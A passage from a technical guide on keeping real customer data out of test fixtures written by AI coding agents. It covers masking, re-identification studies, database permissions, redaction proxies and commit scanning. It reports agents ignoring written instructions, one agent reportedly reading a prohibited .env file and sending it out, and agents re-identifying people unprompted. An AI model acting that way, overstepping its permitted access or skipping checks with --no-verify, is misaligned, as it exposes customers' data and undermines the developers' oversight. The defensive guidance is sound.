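But an attacker can sometimes learn about a customer without finding the right row. If all 11 customers in a group are behind on their payments, anyone who knows that customer 48213 belongs to the group learns that this customer is behind. k-anonymity hides which row in the group belongs to which customer, but it doesn't require the other columns to vary.

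It also depends on someone choosing the right quasi-identifiers. Birth date and postcode are obvious candidates, but the time a customer opened an account and the list of their invoice dates are easier to miss and probably just as unique. If the developer includes all such columns, the script has to generalise them so much that the data may be useless for testing.

Releasing successive masked snapshots can also undo the protection. In an example from Taneja and colleagues, the first release hides people's race but not their nationality, because the program needs nationality. The next version of the program uses race instead, so the second release shows race and hides nationality. A tester who keeps both releases may be able to combine them and learn both. Lucia and colleagues designed kbe-anonymity for this situation and tested it on three Java programs.

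### Matching records with language models

Until recently, matching a masked record to a person took expertise and a lot of work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it from general instructions. The researchers repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. The agent had to find one user's record among those of 1,000 users, given a few of that user's ratings, with some ratings off by a star and dates off by up to three weeks.

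With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original hand-built method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three succeeded in at least 97% of cases. The hand-built method therefore already worked well when the attacker had eight ratings, and the agents' main advantage was that nobody had to build and tune a matching program.

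A masked invoice table resembles the Netflix data because each alias has a series of dates and amounts. An agent with the dates and amounts of two of a customer's purchases might be able to match them to an alias and then find the rest of the customer's history. This would be harder among 50,000 customers than among 1,000, though exact amounts are more distinctive than star ratings.

An agent may also work out whom a masked record describes without being asked. In a separate test with invented people, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases presented as ordinary analysis. A coding agent with a masked snapshot and a support ticket that names the customer is in a similar position. A privacy instruction reduced such matching, but the agents also did worse at their tasks.

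### What masking rules miss

Free text is the hardest part of a database to mask. A common method is to automatically detect and replace names, places and organisations, but the remaining details can still identify someone. Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers from descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and gave the descriptions to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost one to four dollars. These users had linked their LinkedIn pages to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than most people.

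Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether models could still identify people after masking. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, asked models to identify the speakers, and then masked the named entities in a sample of the interviews that had been identifiable. At least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

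The interviews were also based on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. An ordinary customer has left fewer traces online. But a colleague who reads in a support note that a customer's husband died in May may recognize the customer without searching the web. The safest rule is to delete the support_notes column or fill it with invented text.

Other personal data stays in the copy because the masking rules don't cover the place where it is stored. A rule for the email column doesn't mask the same address in a JSON column that records each sign-up request. A JSON value can hold many named fields, and a script that replaces specific ones will miss any that a developer adds later. It is safer to build a new JSON value that contains only approved fields.

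Attachments are often stored outside the database, so an invoice table may contain only a link to a PDF in cloud storage. If the link still works in the development environment, an agent can follow it from a masked row to the customer's real invoice. The masking script should point all such links to a sample file.

Masking rules also go out of date. Suppose the company writes rules for all 24 columns in March, and in June a developer adds a column for delivery instructions. The next snapshot will contain the real instructions, because no rule covers the new column. The company can prevent this by requiring a rule for every column, including those that need no masking, and having the script stop whenever it finds a column without one.

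If the company uses the same masking key for every snapshot, customer 48213 keeps the same alias for years. This makes snapshots easier to compare, but anyone who identifies the customer in one can follow the alias through all the others. Anyone who obtains the key can also calculate the alias of every customer number and so reverse all the aliases. Using a new key for each snapshot limits the damage, but it breaks tests that refer to a particular alias, so developers shouldn't write such tests.

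### What testing loses

Taneja and colleagues give the example of a hospital program that calls one function only for patients from Palau who are over 60. If a masking tool replaces every nationality with "Human", the tests never reach that function. Researchers measure this effect with coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute.

Anonymizing a database can greatly reduce test coverage. Grechanik, Csallner and colleagues (2010) applied k-anonymity to the databases of business applications in *Is Data Privacy Always Good for Software Testing?*. With k set to only 7, coverage fell from more than 70% to less than 30%.

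Taneja and colleagues then tried a gentler technique that, like shuffling, uses only values already in the column. It replaces each value, with a probability the company chooses, by one drawn at random from the same column. These were the results for four Java programs when the probability was 1:

| Program | Coverage with real data | Coverage with masked data | Masked rows identical to some real row |
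|---|---|---|---|
| N2A (supermarket logistics) | 53% | 49% | 31.3% |
| DurboDax (customer support) | 77% | 57% | 0% |
| UnixUsage (usage statistics) | 61% | 56% | 0.01% |
| RiskIt (insurance quotes) | 62% | 53% | 12.3% |

The last column compares only the masked columns, and an attacker can't tell which matches are coincidences. DurboDax lost the most coverage, about 26% of its original level, because its code often checks several columns together and random replacement breaks up the combinations. In the earlier k-anonymity experiments, the loss for the same programs reached 80% of the original level.

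Taneja and colleagues also analysed each program's code to find the columns that affect which statements run. A company can then mask the other columns heavily with little harm to its tests. In N2A, only 61 of 2,514 columns affected which statements ran.

Shrinking a database while masking it can also work. Li, Grechanik and Poshyvanyk (2014), in *Sanitizing And Minimizing Databases For Software Application Test Outsourcing*, grouped similar records and replaced each group with one average record. An average record can be impossible, such as a male patient who has had a hysterectomy, so they also used rules learned from the real data to prevent such combinations. In two Java applications, test coverage fell by no more than 25%, and the databases shrank to less than a tenth of their original size.

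These studies measured coverage, which can stay high while masking hides a bug. In the invoice example, the faulty line runs for every customer with the fixed-width format. A test with the surname Reichel therefore covers that line, but the export works and the test misses the bug.

In *Anonymizing Test Data in Android*, Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues (2024) masked the inputs that triggered 19 known bugs in Android apps, 100 times for each setting, and checked whether the bugs still appeared. When they replaced text with random characters, the bugs appeared in only 11% to 18% of attempts on average. Keeping the original punctuation and symbols raised the average to 49%. One app crashed when a task name contained an apostrophe, and keeping these characters raised the rate for that bug from at most 18% to 99%.

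Masking dates caused similar problems. A birthday app crashed only for people born on 29 February, and the crash never occurred with rounded dates. The generalisation in the example row, which moves every birth date to 1 January, would also hide that bug.

Even the better technique from the Android study would probably fail to reproduce the invoice crash, because it preserves only punctuation and symbols, and the random text contained no accented letters. Suppose a tool kept the surname's length and its two accented letters but put those letters in random positions. There are 210 ways to place two letters in 21 positions, and in 19 of them a two-byte letter crosses the 20-byte limit. The export would crash in about 9% of attempts, and a developer would need 32 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the crash.

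A masking tool could preserve the crash by replacing each letter with another of the same byte length. But a developer would write that rule only after realising that byte length mattered, and by then it's easier to invent a surname. So when a bug doesn't appear in a masked snapshot, it may still depend on the original data.

### A masked branch for each agent

Contractors who used IBM's masking tool Optim told Li and colleagues that masking a large database often took many weeks. A company that runs dozens of agents can't repeat that for each one, but it can mask the data once and let the agents share the masked copy through branches.

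A branch is a copy of a database that at first shares its parent's storage. The system stores a new version of a block of data only when someone changes it, so creating a branch takes seconds even if the database is large. Each agent can change or delete anything in its own branch without affecting the other agents' branches, and the company can delete the branch when the task is finished.

Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, lets developers create a branch and then apply masking rules to its data. Xata, another PostgreSQL host, can mask data while copying it out of production, so that developers and agents branch from a copy that is already masked. Masking before branching is safer because the parent of the agents' branches never contained real data. A company that branches directly from production has to make sure that an agent can't connect to the parent or restore its branch to a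 time before the masking.

Masked branches work well for slow queries, changes to the database's structure and bugs that affect many customers. In the invoice example, though, the export would work for the masked row, so the agent would need some information from production, such as the length of the real surname in bytes. Some companies instead mask query results live as the agent reads production, but that would also hide the surname.

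### A masked row is still a poor fixture

If the agent finds a failing row in its branch, it should not save that row as a fixture. A company that discovers a mistake in its masking rules can replace the snapshot, but it would have to rewrite the repository's history to remove a committed row.

The protection also weakens with time. Wen and Li cite a 2009 argument that data that looks anonymous when released can become identifiable as other information about the same people accumulates. The masking in a fixture committed in 2026 has to withstand the public data and models of every later year. If the company reuses its masking key, the alias in the fixture also matches the same customer's records in every snapshot masked with that key.

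A well-masked row has a believable name, address and bank account number, so a reviewer can't tell whether the agent copied it from the masked branch or from production. The reviewer also can't tell from the row alone which of its 24 columns cause the crash. A masked row is usually still personal data for the company that can link it back to the customer.

An invented record avoids all of this, and the agent can leave the masked row in the branch for the company to delete.

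## What can stop a real record before it is committed?

The most reliable way to keep a customer's record out of a commit is to keep it away from the agent. If the agent needs some production data, the company can redact the data before the agent receives it and scan each commit for anything the redaction missed. Written instructions and human review are weaker safeguards, because agents ignore many instructions and reviewers usually see a commit only after it has reached the code host.

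*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming. It finds that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement, and it lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open problems. For customer data, some of these limits can be set with database permissions, which have existed for decades.

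### Limiting what the agent can read

In the invoice example, the agent's database account could read every column of the customer table. An administrator can create a separate account for agents, which PostgreSQL calls a role, and give it access only to a view, a saved query that behaves like a table:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
CREATE VIEW agent_customer AS
  SELECT customer_id, export_format, plan, language,
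         octet_length(surname) AS surname_bytes
  FROM customer;
GRANT SELECT ON agent_customer TO agent;
```

The agent now gets a "permission denied" error if it asks for everything in the customer table, but it can read all five values in the view, including the two clues to the invoice bug, the export format and the surname's length in bytes. Unlike a privacy prompt, a database permission doesn't depend on what the model decides. In PrivacyPeek, even the strongest privacy prompt left every model with more than half its original exposure rate.

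The drawback is that whoever writes the view has to guess which properties future bugs will depend on. Few people would have thought to include a surname's length in bytes before the invoice export crashed. When the view lacks a needed property, a developer can query for it by hand and pass on the answer, or add a column to the view.

Another option is live masking, in which the database, or a program in front of it, replaces personal values in each query result before the agent receives it. The table structure stays the same, so existing queries still run. Some systems mask only the output and still use the real values to filter rows. A user could then find a birth date among 25,000 possible dates with 15 yes-or-no queries, such as whether the date is before 1980. A debugging agent has little reason to do this, so the weakness is more of a concern with attackers.

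The strictest default is to give agents no connection to production. Modus Create allows its developers to connect agents to test data instead, which could be synthetic data or a masked snapshot. When a bug requires production access, a developer can request it for that task. OWASP recommends short-lived credentials limited to the current task, so that a forgotten connection soon stops working.

These limits fail if the agent can reach the data another way. An agent on a developer's laptop often has the developer's permissions, and a configuration file may contain the production password. OWASP points out that listing that file in .gitignore keeps it out of commits but doesn't stop an agent from reading it. It therefore advises companies to run agents in a container or virtual machine that has no access to the developer's credentials.

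### Redacting data on the way to the agent

Database permissions don't cover logs and error reports, which often contain the same values. *SIExBench* (2026) collects 161 repair tasks from 64 open-source projects whose code exposed sensitive information. "Logs", "password" and "privacy" appear frequently in the titles of the original bug reports.

A logging library can pass every entry through a filter before writing it. As with masked JSON columns, the filter should keep only approved fields:

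```python
ALLOWED = {"export_format", "plan", "language"}

def redact(record):
    return {k: v if k in ALLOWED else "[removed]"
            for k, v in record.items()}
```

Error trackers need the same treatment, preferably applied inside the application so that the values never reach the tracker. Many of them record the local variables at the time of a crash as well as the error message. The message from the invoice crash doesn't contain the surname, but the variables do, and one of them may hold the whole customer record.

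For recorded API responses, the filter has to run before the testing tool saves the recording. Developers should also check old recordings, because a new filter doesn't change files that are already in the repository.

The filter itself needs a test, which should give it an invented value to remove. In 57 of the SIExBench tasks, the developers' tests accepted only the exact output of the original fix, such as `***:***`. A better test checks that the invented password or address is gone, whatever replaced it.

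A company can also put a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy forwards the agent's requests to the real server and redacts the results before returning them to the agent. With the function above, the agent would receive customer 48213's row with three readable values and 21 marked "[removed]".

Removing the surname protects the customer but hides the bug. The proxy could instead describe each value it removes, for example "[text: 21 characters, 23 bytes]" for the surname. The agent could then see that the name is longer than 20 bytes and contains characters that take more than one byte. The description reveals a little about the customer, but much less than the name does.

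The proxy helps only if the agent has no other way to reach real records. An agent that can run shell commands may connect to the database directly or open a spreadsheet from a support ticket. Free text is as hard to redact in the proxy as in a masked copy, so the proxy should withhold the support notes unless the agent needs them.

### Written rules

A rule in an instruction file takes almost no effort to add, but agents don't reliably follow such rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files of 268 public repositories with 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

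The researchers had a language model write a checking script for each instruction that leaves a visible trace in a commit. The model also wrote pairs of invented commits, one obeying the instruction and one breaking it. The researchers kept a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and largely agreed with a second, independently written script. They then ran these scripts on real commits that changed the relevant types of file.

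Of the 2,053 instructions with results, the agents followed 54.4% in every commit checked, 37.3% in none and 8.3% in some but not all. They followed testing instructions less often, with a mean compliance rate of 49.2% compared with 59.8% overall. The mean was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, although the agents had different kinds of instructions to follow.

These figures are rough. The researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 67 implemented their instruction correctly. Half of the instructions had three or fewer commits to check, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but the split remained among instructions with at least five. The study doesn't show how an agent would have behaved without the instruction. It had no separate category for privacy, and only 18 of the instructions with results concerned security.

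An outright prohibition can fail too. A developer using Claude through the Cursor editor had an instruction file that prohibited reading .env, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Claude reportedly read the file anyway and sent the contents to its provider. This is a single second-hand account, but it is a good reason not to rely on a written instruction alone to protect production credentials.

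Voria and colleagues recommend writing each rule as an imperative that names one concrete behaviour, without phrases such as "when appropriate". They also prefer rules that someone can check from the changed files. For example, a script can check every commit against the rule "Use only example.com email addresses in fixtures". To verify "Never query production for customer data", the company would need the database's logs, because a query leaves no trace in a commit.

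### Scanning before the commit and again on the server

Git can run a script called a pre-commit hook before each commit. The script uses `git diff --cached` to read the staged changes and searches them for personal data. If it finds any, it exits with an error code, and Git doesn't create the commit.

Hooks are easy to avoid, however. Git doesn't copy them when someone clones a repository, and a person or an agent can skip this one with `git commit --no-verify`.

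The server should therefore repeat the scan when it receives a push, before it accepts the commits. It has to examine each commit separately, because if the agent adds customer_48213.json in one commit and deletes it in the next, the overall diff doesn't show the file but the record is still in the history. A scan in continuous integration normally runs after the push, so it can report the record but can't keep it off the server.

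*CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a working scanner for 4,687 company repositories that Fermatix AI licenses to researchers. The scanner combines patterns, a dictionary of client and project names, a search for internal network addresses, the secret scanner Gitleaks and a model that finds names. If a serious finding remains after the automatic replacements, the program exits with an error code and the firm holds back the repository.

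In code files, the scanner checks only comments and quoted text, so it can't flag a function name as a person's name. It scans configuration and documentation files in full, which is also the right choice for a JSON fixture. Savenkov did not run the name model on old versions of files because it would have taken too much computing power. A commit hook avoids this problem because it scans only new content.

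### Patterns and checksums

The simplest scanners use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. An expression for email addresses might match letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters or digits, a dot and an ending. Regular expressions work well for values with a distinctive form. In a test reported in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rule-based detection had an F1 score of 100 for email addresses and 95.5 for bank cards. F1 combines precision, the share of findings that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the scanner finds.

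Patterns that detect personal data need adjusting for source code. To remove personal data from the training files for *StarCoder* (2023), a language model for programming, researchers paid 1,399 people to label 12,000 files in 31 programming languages. The researchers' first email pattern had an F1 score of 81.8% on these files, and corrections raised the score to 96.83%.

Some numbers have a check digit that lets a scanner reject most accidental matches. For payment cards, the scanner doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. In Stripe's test number, 4242 4242 4242 4242, the eight 4s become 8s and the eight 2s stay the same:

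8 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 80

A random 16-digit number passes the payment card checksum one time in ten. The check for international bank account numbers is stricter, and a random number passes it about one time in 97.

Real and test card numbers can both pass a checksum, so the scanner also needs a list of permitted test values. It shouldn't ignore every number that fails the checksum, either. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, leave checksums to a later step because someone may still want to review a partly masked number.

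Scanners for passwords and keys often exempt whole folders. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three scanners over 292,527 lines from four open-source projects as if each line were new. Gitleaks reported about 61 findings (0.208 per thousand lines), 49 of them in a single project that keeps imitation keys in its detection rules and fixtures. That project's own scanner skips those files.

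Excluding the fixtures folder from a scan is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms about passwords, but a bad one for personal data, because customer_48213.json would be in that folder. A team that reuses its secret scanner's settings may be excluding the folder already. The team should instead allow individual values, such as the test card above.

### Models that recognise names

Named-entity models can recognise surnames, which patterns can't, because they use the surrounding words. Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, uses patterns and checksums to find card and account numbers and a language-processing model to find names (*Hardening x402*, 2026). It gives each finding a score, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. The scores are rough weights, not probabilities, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such findings are correct.

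Presidio's measured accuracy depends heavily on the material. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), Presidio found 91% of the personal data in clinical notes. In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *PIIBench* (2026) required the exact position and type of each item, and Presidio had the highest F1 score of the eight systems, at only 0.1385.

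OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a newer model, small enough to run on a laptop. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested it on several kinds of text, including code that contained passwords and keys (*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026). The table compares it with the StarCoder researchers' tools and Presidio. The tests counted matches in different ways, so small differences mean little.

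| Detector | Material | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern for email addresses | Source code | 96.2% | 97.5% | *StarCoder* |
| StarCoder's detection model, email addresses | Source code | 97.7% | 98.9% | *StarCoder* |
| StarCoder's detection model, names | Source code | 86.5% | 97.4% | *StarCoder* |
| StarCoder's detection model, usernames | Source code | 52.2% | 74.8% | *StarCoder* |
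| Privacy Filter, passwords and keys | Source code | 74.7% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter, all its categories | Invented text in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter, without extra training | Invented legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Presidio | Clinical notes | 61% | 91% | *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* |

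The results for names in code look good, but a fixture scanner has the harder task of finding real people while ignoring invented ones. Of the 10,018 email addresses that the StarCoder annotators labelled, 1,407 were placeholders and 3,141 were in licence notices, where authors usually give their details voluntarily. The researchers did not train their model to separate these groups because it was poor at telling them apart. A similar scanner would flag an invented person such as Ms García-López in the same way as a real one such as customer 48213.

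They also discarded any detected name without a space to reduce false alarms. In the invoice fixture, the surname Villavicencio-Ordóñez is in its own field and has no space, so this rule would have let it through. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so it might miss this surname too.

The layout of a test file affects the result too. De Bourcy and colleagues gave Privacy Filter short English examples with and without words that identified the type of data. The model found 91.9% of phone numbers and 89.4% of private dates when such a clue came before the value, but 31.8% and 22.0% when there was no clue. It also did worse when the clue was far from the value.

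A JSON fixture has a field name next to every value, which should help the model. A spreadsheet file has column names only in the first row, and a fixed-width export may have none. The scanner could convert each row into pairs of field names and values before it runs the model.

Training a filter on text like the text it will check can make it more accurate. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on 10% of the training examples for the legal and medical test, precision rose from 41.4% to 96.3% and recall from 79.5% to 96.0%. A company could likewise train the filter on its own fixtures, using invented records.

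Hsu and Berlin's model is about a tenth the size of Privacy Filter and took about 20 milliseconds per text on a powerful graphics card, while Privacy Filter took 174. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in at most 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations for each type of data. At that setting, their model found over 99% of email addresses in both of their test collections, and 85% of tax numbers in one and 97% in the other. It covers 12 types of identifier, but not names, postal addresses or birth dates. If its false-alarm rate were the same for commits, it would wrongly stop up to 1.2% of them across the 12 types.

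### Matching against the company's own customers

A company's scanner can check whether an email address is in the production database, rather than judging by whether it looks real. The scanner needs only hashes of the customers' addresses for this, not a readable copy of the list.

A compact way to store them is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For a company with 2 million customers, it works like this:

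1. Convert each production email address to a standard form, for example without capitals or surrounding spaces.
2. Calculate its keyed hash, HMAC(key, address).
3. Use the hash to choose 20 positions in the row and set those bits to 1.
4. Do the same calculation for each possible email address in a new commit, but only read the bits. If any of the 20 is 0, the address is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, it almost certainly is.

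A false alarm happens when other customers' addresses have already set all 20 bits. For n addresses and a false-alarm probability p, the best size m in bits and number of positions k are:

m = −n × ln(p) / (ln 2)²

k = (m / n) × ln 2

For 2 million addresses and a false-positive probability of one in a million, a Bloom filter needs m ≈ 57.5 million bits (7.2 MB) and k ≈ 20 hash functions. About half the bits are then 1, so the chance that all 20 bits checked for a string outside the set are 1 is 1/2²⁰, or roughly one in a million. A commit with 500 candidate strings produces on average 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005 false alarms, or one for every 2,000 commits of this size.

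A sorted list of shortened hashes would also work; the Bloom filter's main advantage is that it takes less space. At eight bytes each, 2 million hashes take 16 MB and cause practically no false alarms.

The hashes must be keyed, as in a masked copy, to stop people from testing guesses. UK mobile numbers, for example, have nine digits after the initial 07, which leaves a billion possibilities. If the filter held unkeyed hashes of 2 million customers' numbers, someone who obtained it could test every possible number in under 17 minutes at a million per second. They would end up with all the customers' numbers and about 1,000 wrong ones. An attacker could test email addresses from old data breaches in the same way.

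The key also has to be kept from the filter's users. If the company puts both on every laptop, any developer or agent can check whether a particular person is a customer. It is safer to keep both on an internal server that receives candidate strings from the hook, limits the number of requests and doesn't store the strings. The hashes are probably still personal data for the company.

Exact matching against customer records works for email addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers and bank account numbers, but not for birth dates. If 2 million customers share about 25,000 possible birth dates, each date belongs to about 80 customers, so nearly every plausible birth date in a test would match. Surnames also produce false matches because some, such as Page, Price and Field, are ordinary words in code. Short numbers can match by chance. With 2 million eight-digit account numbers in use, one in 50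 random eight-digit numbers would match.

Combinations of values are more useful than single values. Suppose 200 customers have the same full name. An invented customer with that name and a random birth date would match one of them about 0.8% of the time (200 / 25,000 possible birth dates). The scanner could therefore hash the name and birth date together, if it can tell which values belong to the same record.

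The method finds only values it has been given, in a form it can recognise. It misses an address in a screenshot or a phone number split across two fields. It also misses a relative mentioned in a support worker's notes, and a customer who signed up after the filter was last built. The company should rebuild the filter every night to add new customers and remove people who have asked for erasure. Some matches will be harmless, because employees may be customers too and developers' addresses appear in licence notices.

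No method would catch everything in the invoice fixture, but together they cover most of its identifying values:

| Value | Patterns and checksums | Name-finding model | Match with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | Finds real and invented addresses | Finds real and invented addresses | Finds only customers' addresses |
| phone | Finds it, but also flags other long numbers | Usually needs the field name | Finds it after standardising spaces and country codes |
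| iban | Finds it and checks its form | Usually finds it | Finds it |
| surname | Misses it | May find it, but can't tell if it is real | Too many accidental matches |
| date_of_birth | Flags every date | Usually needs the field name | Reliable only with the full name |
| support_notes | Finds only numbers and email addresses in the text | Finds names in the text | Finds only known identifiers in the text |

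### What GitHub and GitLab scan for

GitHub's built-in secret scanning doesn't cover personal data. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists three categories: credentials for particular services, general credentials such as private keys, and passwords that an AI model detects. The additions in *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026) are also credentials, for services such as Cloudflare and Figma. GitHub can block a push that contains a supported credential, but it would accept the invoice fixture.

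Paying GitHub customers can add their own rules. GitHub's *Custom patterns* explains that a company can define regular expressions for one repository or the whole organisation and block any push that matches. According to *Regex for GitHub Secret Scanning*, these expressions can search for personal data. They work well for catching the company's own customer-number format, but they can't calculate a checksum or look up a customer.

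*GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* reports that coding agents have been able to run GitHub's secret scanning through its MCP server since March 2026. An agent can check its work before it commits, but the standard scan looks for credentials rather than customer records.

Similarly, GitLab's archived manual page *Detected secrets* describes more than 100 default patterns, mostly for specific types of credential, and tells users to write custom rules for anything else. An older page, *Secret Detection*, lists US Social Security numbers among the defaults, though. *Custom Rules for Secret Detection* outlines a plan for custom patterns in pipelines and when the server receives a push.

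### What a reviewer should look for

Pull request review happens after the commit, too late to keep a record out of the commit history. Only a person who reads the changes before the commit can do that, but a pull request reviewer can still keep the record out of the main branch.

OWASP recommends reviewing each file in an agent's pull request separately instead of relying on the description. It also suggests a CODEOWNERS file, which assigns reviewers to particular files or folders. A team could use one to send every new fixture, recording and seed file to someone who knows what customer data looks like.

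That reviewer should check:

- whether the file name, test name or commit message contains a customer or ticket number
- whether the record has fields that the test doesn't need, especially free text
- whether email addresses, phone numbers and cards use the reserved fictional values
- whether details fit together suspiciously well, such as a street, city and postcode that match, or a sign-up time recorded to the millisecond
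- whether the agent can identify the value that triggers the bug, and the test still fails on the old code when everything else has a default value

The team can make real records much easier to catch by requiring test data that is obviously invented. Reviewers can then send back any file that contains a believable address.

### A sample rule and policy

This rule for an instruction file draws on Modus Create's policy, which requires mock data in tests and placeholders such as "user_123" in logs. It is written for a project that has a scanning script and a function for making test customers.

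```text
Test data
- Never copy customer data from a database, ticket, log, error
  report or API response into a file, commit message or pull request.
- Create test customers with make_customer(). Set only the fields
  that the test needs.
- Use example.com for email addresses and 1 Example Street for
  postal addresses.
- Use a real test database, but fill it with invented customers.
- If an invented customer does not reproduce the bug, stop and ask.
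  Do not save the real record.
- Run scripts/check_personal_data before every commit. Never use
  --no-verify.
```

The fourth line prevents the confusion between a ban on mocks and a ban on invented data. The fifth gives the agent something to do when it gets stuck. Since the agent may ignore any of these lines, the team's policy should have a separate means of enforcement for each requirement:

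| Fixture policy | Enforcement |
|---|---|
| Agents have no production access by default. A developer can request a restricted view for one bug. | A separate database role with a password that expires the same day |
| Fixtures, recordings, snapshots and seed files contain only invented people. | A scan in the commit hook and again on the server, including a match against production identifiers |
| The scan covers every folder. Exceptions apply to single values. | A second person approves changes to the scanner's settings |
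| Someone other than the agent's user approves each new data file. | A CODEOWNERS rule and a required review |
| A developer who needs a real record to investigate a bug keeps it outside the repository. | Restricted storage that deletes files automatically after a set time |
| Anyone who finds a real record in the repository reports it the same day and doesn't just delete the file. | A named contact who decides on removal from the history and on notification |

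The team should scan its existing fixtures before adopting the policy. Otherwise the agent may model its next test on a customer record that someone committed years ago.
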